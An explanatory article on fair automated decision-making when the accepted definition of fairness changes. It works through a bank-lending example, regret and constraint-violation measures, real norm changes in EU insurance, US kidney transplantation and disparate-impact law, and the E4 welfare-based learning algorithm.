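# Fair decision-making when the accepted definition of fairness changes over time

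## What does it mean for the definition of fairness to change?

Many organisations use software to make repeated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview for a job, which patient receives the next donated organ, or who sees an advertisement. Laws and regulators often require these decisions to be fair. A program can meet that requirement only after someone has turned it into a precise rule, for instance that two groups must get loans at the same rate. Computer scientists have proposed many such rules, and several conflict with one another. In most of their research, they take one definition as given and look for the most accurate or most profitable way to satisfy it.

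The definition can change while the system is running. A regulator may tighten a limit, a legislature may extend protection to a new group, or the public may come to think that some other quantity ought to be equal. Below, the *norm* is the definition of fairness that the people or institutions with a say over the system accept at a given time, and a *norm change* is a change in that definition. Fairness is prone to such changes because people disagree about it in ways that more data would not settle. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) call it an "essentially contested construct" in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*. Systems already in use adapt badly to norm changes. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that methods which train a fair system by trial and error usually assume that its designers know the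 fairness preference beforehand, and require complete retraining if it turns out to be different.

### Deciding in rounds

*Sequential decision-making* means making decisions one round after another, where earlier outcomes inform later decisions. In the bare mathematical version, which Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, sets out as a game, each round has three steps. The learner commits to a choice, pays a loss that measures how bad the choice was, and receives some feedback about that loss. For decisions about people under a norm, a fuller version of the round is more useful:

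1. People arrive, such as this month's loan applicants, and the system receives some information about each.
2. The system applies its current rule and decides.
3. Outcomes follow. Some borrowers repay and some default.
4. Objections follow. Applicants complain, an auditor publishes a figure, a regulator announces a new requirement.
5. The operator, or an algorithm acting for the operator, updates the rule for the next round.

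It matters a good deal when the norm becomes available. An operator may have it in writing before step 2, discover it only at step 4, or never get an explicit statement of it.

The outcomes in step 3 are also incomplete. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) stress in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that a bank cannot find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bank also tends to have the least data about groups that lenders excluded in the past. One remedy is exploration, which means approving some applicants whose repayment is hard to predict, partly to learn from them. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, describe a recruitment test on 88,666 job applications in which a method that used exploration more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, while the estimated quality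 of the selected candidates also rose. But exploration adds randomness, so two applicants with similar features may get different answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach non-discrimination law.

### Four definitions

*Demographic parity* requires that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. For a lender with groups A and B, that means

$$\Pr(\text{approve} \mid A) = \Pr(\text{approve} \mid B).$$

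*Equal opportunity* requires that qualified people in each group receive favourable decisions at equal rates:

$$\Pr(\text{approve} \mid A, \text{would repay}) = \Pr(\text{approve} \mid B, \text{would repay}).$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity because they found two faults in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing good applicants in group A and arbitrary ones in group B, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a lender who predicts every outcome correctly if repayment rates differ between the groups, whereas equal opportunity always permits such a lender.

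*Individual fairness* requires that similar people be treated similarly, given a measure of similarity. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, make this exact. A metric $d(x,y)$ assigns a distance between 0 and 1 to every pair of people, a rule $M$ assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and the rule is fair if

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y,$$

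where $D$ is the distance between the two people's outcome probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can simply be the difference between their chances of approval. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may then differ by at most ten percentage points. Everything depends on who supplies $d$. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they assume that it stays public and open to "continual refinement". So their definition has a place for norm change built into it: the inequality stays put and the metric moves.

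A *welfare function* turns the benefits received by each group into one score to be maximised. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard examples. Utilitarian welfare is the average of the groups' benefits, and egalitarian welfare is the benefit of the worst-off group. Between them lies a continuous family, the power means,

$$W_p(v_1,\dots,v_g) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{g}\textstyle\sum_i v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

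where $p=1$ gives the average and lower values of $p$ put more weight on whoever has least. (At $p=0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean.) Unlike the other definitions, a welfare function never declares a rule fair or unfair. It only ranks rules, and a change of norm can be as slight as a change in $p$.

### A lending example

Each month 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply to a bank for loans. In group A 60% would repay, and in group B 40% would, so there are 360 good borrowers in A and 160 in B. Suppose, unrealistically, that the bank can tell exactly who would repay. It then makes no prediction errors, so anything that goes wrong afterwards is due to the fairness norm.

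If the bank approves exactly those applicants who would repay, it fully satisfies equal opportunity, because every applicant who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to. It also approves 60% of A and 40% of B. If the norm then changes to demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, the same rule applied to the same people violates it by 20 percentage points.

To comply and still make 520 loans, the bank must approve 52% of each group, which is 312 people in A and 208 in B. It must therefore reject 48 people in A who would have repaid and approve 48 in B who will not repay.

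| | Approve exactly the repayers | Approve 52% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in A | 360 (60%) | 312 (52%) |
| Approvals in B | 160 (40%) | 208 (52%) |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 0 |
| Share of A's repayers approved | 100% | 86.7% |
| Share of B's repayers approved | 100% | 100% |
| Gap in equal opportunity | 0 | 13.3 points |
| Decisions that misjudge repayment | 0 | 96 |

A change in either direction between demographic parity and equal opportunity can cause a violation. A bank that had complied with demographic parity for years would be 13 points off on the day the norm became equal opportunity. The bank might not find out. Anyone can check demographic parity from the decisions alone, but checking equal opportunity requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and a real bank does not know that.

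Individual fairness gives a different result again if its metric puts two applicants at distance zero whenever they would both repay or both default. The first rule in the table satisfies individual fairness under this metric, but the 52% rule does not, because a good borrower's chance of a loan is now 87% in A and 100% in B, while a bad borrower's is zero in A and 20% in B. A society that wanted both equal approval rates and individual fairness could revise the metric. Dwork and colleagues mention that some college admissions offices already make a similar adjustment by adding points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

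When a welfare function is used to judge fairness, the result depends on what counts as a benefit. If every approved loan is worth 1 to the borrower's group, the benefits per applicant go from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.52 for both groups, and egalitarian welfare rises from 0.40 to 0.52. But a default can hurt the borrower too. If a default counts as −1, group B's benefit under the 52% rule becomes (160 − 48)/400, or 0.28, so egalitarian welfare falls from 0.40 to 0.28. The measure of benefit is therefore as much a part of the norm as the formula is, since two people who accept the same welfare function can disagree about whether the bank should change its rule.

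### Data drift and norm change

*Data drift* is a change in the population or its outcomes while the definition of fairness stays the same. Suppose that group B's finances improve and 50% of its applicants would now repay. A bank that approves exactly the applicants who would repay now approves half of group B's applicants, and its gap in approval rates shrinks from 20 points to 10.

The measured gap can also change when the population has not, either because the bank altered its rule or by chance. If applicants in A repay with probability 0.6 and those in B with probability 0.4, independently of one another, chance alone moves the monthly gap with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Chance could therefore account for a reading of 17 followed by one of 23. A change in the measured gap is a change in measured fairness under a fixed definition, and it may or may not be a sign of drift.

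A norm can change without affecting any such measurement. In the lending example, the 20-point gap was there all along, but it first counted as an irrelevant by-product and later as a violation. No monitor that watches only applicants and decisions could have detected that change.

Most research on "dynamic" or "long-term" fairness concerns changing data rather than a changing definition of fairness. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into four settings: populations that respond to a series of decisions, deployment data that differ from the training data, effects that appear only after a delay, and predictions that alter what they predict. In all four, the population or its data change. *FairSense* (2025) presents a simulated lending system in which feedback widens the gap between two groups until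 the system violates demographic parity, the requirement from the start. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) studies how to monitor and enforce fairness in a running system, modelled as a series of coin tosses in which the coins' biases may change while the definition of fairness stays fixed.

Drift and norm change do cause each other, however. If the bank starts lending to 48 more people in B who will default, their later credit records may get worse, or access to credit may help the group as a whole. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, 2026) models this kind of feedback by letting people's qualification scores respond to the decisions made about them. In this model, if a fairness rule never lowers any group's acceptance rate, putting enough weight on fairness reduces the delayed costs whenever disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even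 point would end up in a state less costly to the lender if accepted than if rejected. The 52% rule does lower A's acceptance rate, so the lender's gains on B must also outweigh its losses on A. These results concern data drift under a fixed definition, but they are relevant to how a new norm will affect the population once it is in force.

*On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (2021) shows influence in the other direction, using the example of an imagined online supermarket during a pandemic. At first, the supermarket requires that all shoppers have equal access to items. When panic buying clogs the site, it gives elderly shoppers priority between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days. When stock runs low, it limits shoppers to 20 items per trip. The government then insists that health-related items stay free of any restriction, which contradicts both new requirements. A change in demand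 or supply led to each of the first two norm changes.

Norm changes differ in what they demand of an operator, and the lending example can put numbers on this.

**A new threshold.** A weaker version of demographic parity requires only that the disadvantaged group's approval rate be at least 80% of the other group's. Hardt and colleagues discuss it in connection with the "80% rule" of the legal literature. The bank's original rule fails this test too, since its approval rates of 40% and 60% give a ratio of about 67%. To pass with 520 loans, the bank can approve 339 people in A and 181 in B, which means rejecting 21 people who would repay and approving 21 who would default. Tightening the requirement from 80% to full equality raises each of those figures to 48, and the operator can find the new rule by solving the same problem again with the data it already has.

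**A new protected group.** Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are single parents and 80 of them would repay. The original rule approves 40% of single parents and 55% of everyone else. If single parents gain protection under demographic parity, that 15-point gap becomes a violation. The bank probably never recorded who was a single parent, so it could not have noticed the gap and would have to collect that data before adapting.

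The definition of fairness can change to **a new kind of criterion**, such as from equal opportunity to demographic parity, or from either of them to a welfare function. The new criterion may depend on quantities that the old one ignored. In political advertising, for example, several criteria are possible. Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2025), in *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback*, note that some regulations suggest platforms should give parties equal opportunity to advertise. Here "equal opportunity" has its everyday sense, which is closer to demographic parity than to the definition above. The rules leave unclear whether the parties' budgets, prices, views or reach should be equal, and whether "equal" means the same for every registered party or in proportion to past votes.

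Only a small part of the literature allows the norm itself to change. In Cousins and colleagues' model, an adversary may replace the welfare function at any step, to represent changing social ideals, and the system must respond with either a nearly optimal policy for the new function or an openly declared exploratory action. Zhou and colleagues' work is a less clear case. They write that definitions of fairness evolve with changing norms, and their mathematics allows the penalties for unfairness to vary from round to round. But their experiments test learning under a fixed norm, because each party's target share of advertising stays the same throughout each trial. The revenue varies, and in one arm so does the pattern of information that the platform receives about choices it did not make.

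### Measuring how well a system adapts

Researchers judge a learner in a changing world against a *comparator*, which is a rule or sequence of rules chosen with hindsight. We write $\ell_t(x)$ for the loss of rule $x$ in round $t$, and $x_t$ for the rule the learner used in that round.

*Static regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single fixed rule:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) \;-\; \min_{u} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

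Some papers, Zhou and colleagues among them, call this weak regret. *Dynamic regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best sequence of rules, which may change every round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{u} \ell_t(u).$$

Definitions of dynamic regret vary slightly. *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader* (2025) defines it against any chosen sequence $u_1,\dots,u_T$. The most demanding choice is the sequence of the best decisions in each round.

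Dynamic regret can reveal a failure to adapt that static regret hides. In a simple example, the bank chooses between its two rules for 1,000 rounds. The norm is equal opportunity for the first 500 rounds and demographic parity for the last 500. The loss in each round is 0 if the rule in use meets the current norm and 1 if it does not. A bank that approves exactly the repayers throughout has a total loss of 500. Approving 52% of each group throughout would also have given a loss of 500, so no fixed rule does better and the bank's static regret is 0. Its dynamic regret is 500, because switching rules when the norm changed would have given a loss of 0. A bank that switched rules ten rounds late would have a dynamic regret of 10 and a static regret of −490.

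(The restriction to two rules matters. A bank that could afford 600 loans a month might approve every repayer plus 80 defaulters in B. That gives both groups an approval rate of 60% and satisfies both norms at once, at the price of 80 bad loans every month.)

Static regret can also be low when the learner keeps learning. In Orabona's opening example, a player guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 each round and incurs a loss equal to the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps static regret below $4 + 4\ln T$ whatever the numbers are, or about 32 after 1,000 rounds. If the hidden number is 0 for 500 rounds and 1 for the next 500, the averaging player ends with a static regret of about 0.6, well below that bound, but a dynamic regret of about 251. By the last round, the player has seen the new number 499 times, but the guess has risen only to about one half. A system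 with this guarantee can learn from every round and still apply a blend of the old and new standards long after the old one has lapsed.

Dynamic regret also does not show *what* changed. Zhou and colleagues give a two-round example in which a platform sells each round's advertising space to one of three parties, each of which should end up with a third. Only party 1 pays in the first round, and only party 2 in the second. Selling to party 1 and then party 2 earns 2 and incurs fairness penalties of 2, for a net reward of 0. Repeating the best single choice earns 1 and incurs penalties of 8/3, for a net reward of −5/3. (Their printed calculation credits the repeated choice with an income of 2, although by their own figures the second sale earns nothing.) The target stays at one third throughout. The two comparators differ by 5/3, of which 1 is extra revenue, because the paying party changed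 between rounds. The other 2/3 is a smaller fairness penalty, because selling to two parties in turn comes closer to equal thirds than selling to one party twice. That part would remain even if every party paid the same in both rounds. Neither part comes from a change of norm, so low dynamic regret here would not show that a learner can follow such a change.

The same goes for *variation*, the total distance the target moves over the whole period. A common version is the path length of the comparator sequence,

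$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert .$$

Each of the bank's rules can be described by its two approval rates. The norm change moves the target from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.52, 0.52), a distance of 0.144. If the norm had moved gradually along the same straight line over a hundred rounds, the variation would still be 0.144, while a norm that switched back and forth every round would produce a variation of about 144 over the 1,000 rounds. In the drift example, Group B's improved finances would move the target for equal opportunity from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.60, 0.50), adding 0.1 to the variation. Variation matters because, as *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) recounts, no learner can in the worst case keep dynamic regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds unless something limits how the comparators or the losses move. A guarantee in terms of variation looks the same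 whether the population or the norm moved, so to find out which of them a theorem covers, one has to look at what its model allows to vary and what the learner observes about it.

In the bank example above, the loss was the breach of the norm itself. Usually the loss is something else, such as money or wrong predictions, and fairness is a separate requirement. *Constraint violation* is the total amount by which decisions break the fairness requirement in force. It must be measured separately from regret because, as Gajane and colleagues observe, one can easily build systems with optimal regret and unacceptable unfairness. Suppose the bank's loss is the number of wrong decisions it makes about repayment, and the norm is demographic parity with a tolerance of 5 points. The old rule makes no wrong decisions, so no comparator can have a lower loss, but it exceeds the tolerance by 15 points every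 month, or 180 over a year. The 52% rule has no violation but makes 96 wrong decisions a month.

How to add up the violations is also a choice. Gohar and colleagues describe a line of work that measures long-term bias as the difference between the groups' cumulative totals. On that measure, a month that favours A by 20 points and a month that favours B by 20 points cancel out, even though the people refused in the first month are not the people favoured in the second. Adding up the size of each month's violation instead gives 40.

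## How have accepted definitions of fairness changed in practice?

In the lending example, the norm changed overnight, it changed for every applicant at once, and nobody reopened the bank's earlier decisions. Real norm changes vary on all three points. The cases below come from insurance, organ transplantation, US discrimination law and opinion polling. None of them is a case of data drift. For example, women's driving did not get worse when European insurers had to stop charging them less, and patients' kidney function did not change when the formula for assessing it was replaced.

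### Insurance prices for men and women

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to offer men and women equal premiums and benefits in new contracts from 21 December 2007. But it let member states exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, so in many countries women went on paying less for car insurance. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down on 1 March 2011 in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*. The judges objected that the exemption had no time limit, so it could have indefinitely preserved the unequal treatment that the directive was meant to end. They let it remain in force until 21 December 2012, which gave insurers almost 22 months' notice.

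Test-Achats called the ruling a victory for both men and women, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). The European insurers' federation answered that the price differences rested on solid actuarial evidence and that some groups would now pay more. Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, describes the ruling as a sharp departure from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports. In terms of individual fairness, the similarity metric changed, so two drivers who differ only in sex now count as the same, whereas they used to count as different because their expected claims differed.

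Insurers had to stop using sex to set prices. In *Insurance*, the law firm CMS expected women to pay more for car insurance and men to receive smaller annuities. Men had been receiving more per year because they die younger. In a hypothetical example, men's car insurance claims average €600 a year and women's €400. With equal numbers of each, the break-even premium for everyone is €500. If the higher price for women drives some of them away and men become 60% of customers, the break-even premium rises to €520. This further €20 increase comes from data drift caused by the norm change.

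According to guidelines reported by vLex, the European Commission interpreted the ruling as applying only to contracts concluded after 21 December 2012. Two otherwise identical customers could therefore pay prices set under different norms, depending on when they had signed.

### Kidney function and waiting time

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a low figure means poor function. Before 2021, US laboratories typically reported one figure for Black patients and another for everyone else. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the practice came from studies in which people who identified as Black had higher creatinine levels. The adjustment raised Black patients' eGFR by about 16 to 18%, according to HCPLive, making their disease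 look milder than it was.

The race adjustment mattered for transplants because patients who are not yet on dialysis start to accrue waiting time only when their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted eGFR of 18 would have had an adjusted figure of about 21, and so would not have started to accrue waiting time.

In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula for estimating kidney function that does not include race. In June 2022 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, approved a ban on formulas that include race, effective 27 July. Transplant programs may use any formula without a race variable, according to the national registry of transplant recipients (SRTR, 2024). So the new norm prohibits race as an input but does not require any particular pattern of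 results.

People already waiting still had start dates that the old formula had delayed. The board's remedy, set out in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022), passed unanimously on 5 December 2022 and took effect a month later. Transplant programs had until 3 January 2024 to review their waiting lists. Under UNOS's *Implementation notice*, they had to find the candidates registered as Black or African American, check whether a race-neutral formula would have qualified them sooner, and submit corrections. Programs therefore had to use race again to undo the effects of a formula that used it. They also had to write to every kidney candidate, of any race, before and after the review. Each correction request required documents showing an eGFR above 20 with the race adjustment that would have been 20 or less without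 it, so programs needed old test results.

More than 21,000 people gained waiting time, just over a year and a half on average, according to the American Kidney Fund. The figures come from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which HealthDay (2026) describes as quasi-experimental. The study links the correction to about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. It was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the same period could account for part of that increase. The correction came too late for some patients, which raises the question of what the network owed them. Every field that changes a standard faces a similar question.

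### Disparate impact in the United States

A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the Supreme Court first recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

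In 1978, the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures gave employers the 80% threshold used in the lending example. Federal agencies would generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but a ratio below the threshold was not illegal in itself. An employer could show that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, and a claimant could then reply that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The bank's original rule falls below the threshold, but the bank could answer that it had approved everyone who would repay and nobody else. The old norm was therefore much looser than demographic parity.

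President Trump set out to end disparate-impact liability. His order of 23 April 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), told federal agencies to stop using it as far as possible. A president cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so agencies have been making the change one by one.

Lending shows the sequence most clearly. Since 1977, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to judgments of creditworthiness. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) replaced this with a statement that the Act does not recognise the effects test. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the bureau proposed the rule on 13 November 2025 and published it on 22 April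 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Lenders thus had 90 days' notice of the final text and 250 days' notice of the proposal. In practice the norm had already changed. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress that spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

Most lenders did not have to change their scoring systems. The new rule removes a ground for complaint about unequal results, but lenders may still keep differences between groups small, provided they do not use race or another protected trait to decide who gets a loan. Using such traits was already illegal under the old rule, except in special programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and the bureau has added restrictions on those programmes. It expected modest one-time costs for lenders and acknowledged that some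 consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

The two sides disagree about both law and fairness. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes organisations to rebalance those outcomes by race, which breaches the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. The CFPB relied mainly on the text of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits. The bureau read the Act as lacking the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow disparate-impact claims under other statutes. It added that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies, or to avoid innovation.

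Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule. Many critics argued that the Act's text, history and purpose, along with decades of interpretation by agencies and courts, support an effects test, which does not require proof of intent. They also thought such a test was becoming more important as lenders adopt complex AI systems. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows an effects test. The legal dispute reflects a disagreement about whether fairness concerns only how a lender decides or also who gets a loan.

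As of early December 2026, the new lending rule is in force but is being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn it on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such lawsuit.

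Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, but the federal government is withdrawing its support for them. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. In the office's view, the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). By then it had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

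In December 2025, the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Education Department rescinded its rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

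US fair-housing rules have changed repeatedly. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a disparate-impact rule in 2013, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. According to NCSHA, which represents state housing agencies, the first Trump administration then revised the rule. The Biden administration restored the 2013 version in 2023, and in January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to remove it and leave disparate-impact questions to the courts.

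Some states are moving the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block. The association argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

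### A slow change in public opinion

Opinions about fairness can change without anyone issuing a rule. Since 1937 the pollster Gallup has asked Americans whether they would vote for a qualified woman for president, a question about treating job candidates equally. The share who said yes rose from 33% in 1937 to 53% in 1969, 76% in 1978 and 92% in 1999, an average of slightly less than one percentage point a year. Chance alone moves the difference between two polls of 1,000 people each by about two points, so comparing one year's poll with the next could easily have failed to show the trend.

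The trend was uneven, with a 13-point rise between 1969 and 1971, and the wording of the question also changed. In 1937 Gallup asked about a woman who was "qualified in every other respect", which implied that her sex was a defect. Gallup also polled different people each time, so its figures reflect both people changing their minds and younger generations replacing older ones. Separating the two effects requires questioning the same people repeatedly, as one study of kidney allocation judgments did.

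The accepted definition of fairness does not change on a single date. An operator could set a date by adopting whatever view a majority holds, but its system would then switch abruptly when support first passed 50% in a poll, and might switch back after the next poll.

### What the usual models include

The cases differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to write down a model of a changing norm.

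| Change | Pace | Notice | Earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU insurance prices | Abrupt | Almost 22 months | Left alone |
| Race-free kidney formula | Abrupt | One to two months | Left alone at first |
| Kidney waiting times | Abrupt, with a year to comply | One month | Reopened and backdated |
| US lending rule | Abrupt on paper, earlier in enforcement | 90 days from final text | Government reviewing some old court orders |
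| Votes for a woman president | Gradual | None | No decisions to reopen |

The entry about court orders reflects the 2025 executive order. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* describes it as pushing agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift injunctions and settlements already won on disparate-impact grounds.

Standard models of online learning handle both abrupt and gradual change. A guarantee that depends on the number of switches suits the legal cases, where the norm changes rarely and by a large step. A guarantee that depends on path length is more useful for changes like the Gallup trend, which moves a little every year.

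In the models, the learner sees the requirement either just before each choice or only afterwards, so it never gets notice comparable to the insurers' 22 months. An insurer that revised its prices monthly would have known the new norm about 22 rounds ahead and could have prepared for the switch. A modeller could represent this by revealing each norm a fixed number of rounds early.

Reversals are also allowed, but path length counts the change back in full, even though an operator who kept the old rule on file could easily restore it. Given the history of the housing rule, keeping the old rule on file would be sensible.

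Differences between jurisdictions are harder to fit into the usual model, which has one learner facing one requirement at a time. One can add a constraint for each state, but many guarantees assume that at least one rule satisfies all the constraints, and the mortgage bankers complain that no lawful rule does. A lender could use different rules in different states, but that would not help if state and federal law conflict over the same loan.

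When a norm is relaxed, constraint violation is not very informative. A lender that ignores the CFPB's change and one that responds by letting its gaps grow have the same total, since neither has a new violation. Their applicants may still fare very differently.

The usual models leave out retroactive change altogether. Let $k(t)$ be the norm in force in round $t$, and $f_k(x)$ the loss of rule $x$ under norm $k$. The learner's total loss is normally

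$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{k(t)}(x_t),$$

so each decision is scored once, under the norm of its own day. If the latest norm applies to all earlier decisions, the total becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{k(T)}(x_t).$$

In the 1,000-round example, a bank that switches rules exactly when the norm changes has a dynamic regret of 0 by the first measure. By the second measure, all of its first 500 rounds become violations, and a comparator that used the 52% rule from the start has none, so the bank's regret is 500. No learner could have avoided this without knowing the future norm or breaking the one then in force. The transplant network could avoid the problem because it could still change the effect of an old decision, by recalculating a candidate's waiting time while the candidate was on the list. A model of this would have to let the learner revise earlier decisions in each round as well as make new ones.

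## What can be guaranteed when each new definition is announced?

The insurers and transplant programs had the new norm in writing before they had to apply it. A system in that position can comply with a new norm from the first decision onwards, however often the norm changes, if it has experimented enough and the population stays the same (no data drift). Cousins and colleagues proved this for norms that take the form of welfare functions, in the model mentioned earlier where an adversary may announce a new one at every step.

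### The model

They use a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of decisions with lasting effects. At each step the world is in one of finitely many states, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For a lender, a state might describe how indebted each group is, and an action might be a pair of approval rates. Usually each action earns a single reward, but here it earns one for each of $g$ groups. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value to group $i$ is the total reward that the group can expect from state $s$ onwards, with rewards shrinking by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step:

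$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

A welfare function $W$, such as one of the power means, takes these values as the groups' benefits. Cousins and colleagues leave the choice of $W$ to society. Each step then has three parts:

1. The adversary announces a welfare function $W_t$.
2. The system either takes an exploratory action or outputs a policy.
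3. After an exploratory action, the system observes the rewards and the next state. After a policy, it observes no rewards, and the adversary may move it to any state.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system must meet two conditions, however long it runs. The number of exploratory actions, which it takes when it cannot yet identify a good enough policy, must stay below a fixed bound. Every policy it outputs must score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible policy under $W_t$, the norm in force at that moment.

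This is a different kind of guarantee from regret, because no single action can be judged fair or unfair on its own. Suppose one action gives the two groups rewards of (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). The best policy for the worse-off group is to choose between them by tossing a coin, and neither result is a mistake. The best policy can also depend on where the groups started, since a group that began with an advantage should get less afterwards.

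### How E4 works

The algorithm is called E4, for Equitable Explicit Explore Exploit. It sorts states into three kinds and acts differently in each.

A state is *unknown* until E4 has tried every action there a set number of times. In an unknown state, E4 takes the action it has tried least. After enough trials of every action, it uses the averages from those trials as its permanent estimates of the rewards and of where each action leads.

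When E4 is in a known state, it calculates the best chance of reaching an unknown state within $T$ steps. If that chance is above a small threshold, the state is *outer-known*, and E4 makes an escape attempt, heading for an unknown state until it reaches one or $T$ steps have passed. E4 sets $T$ so that everything after $T$ steps can affect welfare by at most $\varepsilon/6$.

If the chance is below the threshold, the state is *inner-known*. The unknown states are then too hard to reach to matter much, and E4 can plan with the estimates it has. Let $d_{s,a}$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, discounted in the same way as the rewards. Group $i$'s value is

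$$\sum_{s,a} d_{s,a} R_i(s,a),$$

which is linear in $d$. The requirement that visits to each state match arrivals there is linear too. If $W$ is concave, finding the best $d$ is therefore a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently. The policy then takes each action in proportion to its $d_{s,a}$.

Only this last calculation uses the announced welfare function. The earlier steps are the same for every norm, except for a number $\lambda$ that limits how steep a welfare function may be. If no group's value changes by more than $\eta$, welfare may change by at most $\lambda\eta$. The average and the minimum both have $\lambda = 1$.

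With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the number of exploratory actions is at most of the order of

$$S^2 A \left(\frac{\lambda R_{\max}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)} \log_{1/\gamma} \frac{\lambda R_{\max}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)^{3} \log\frac{SAg}{\delta}.$$

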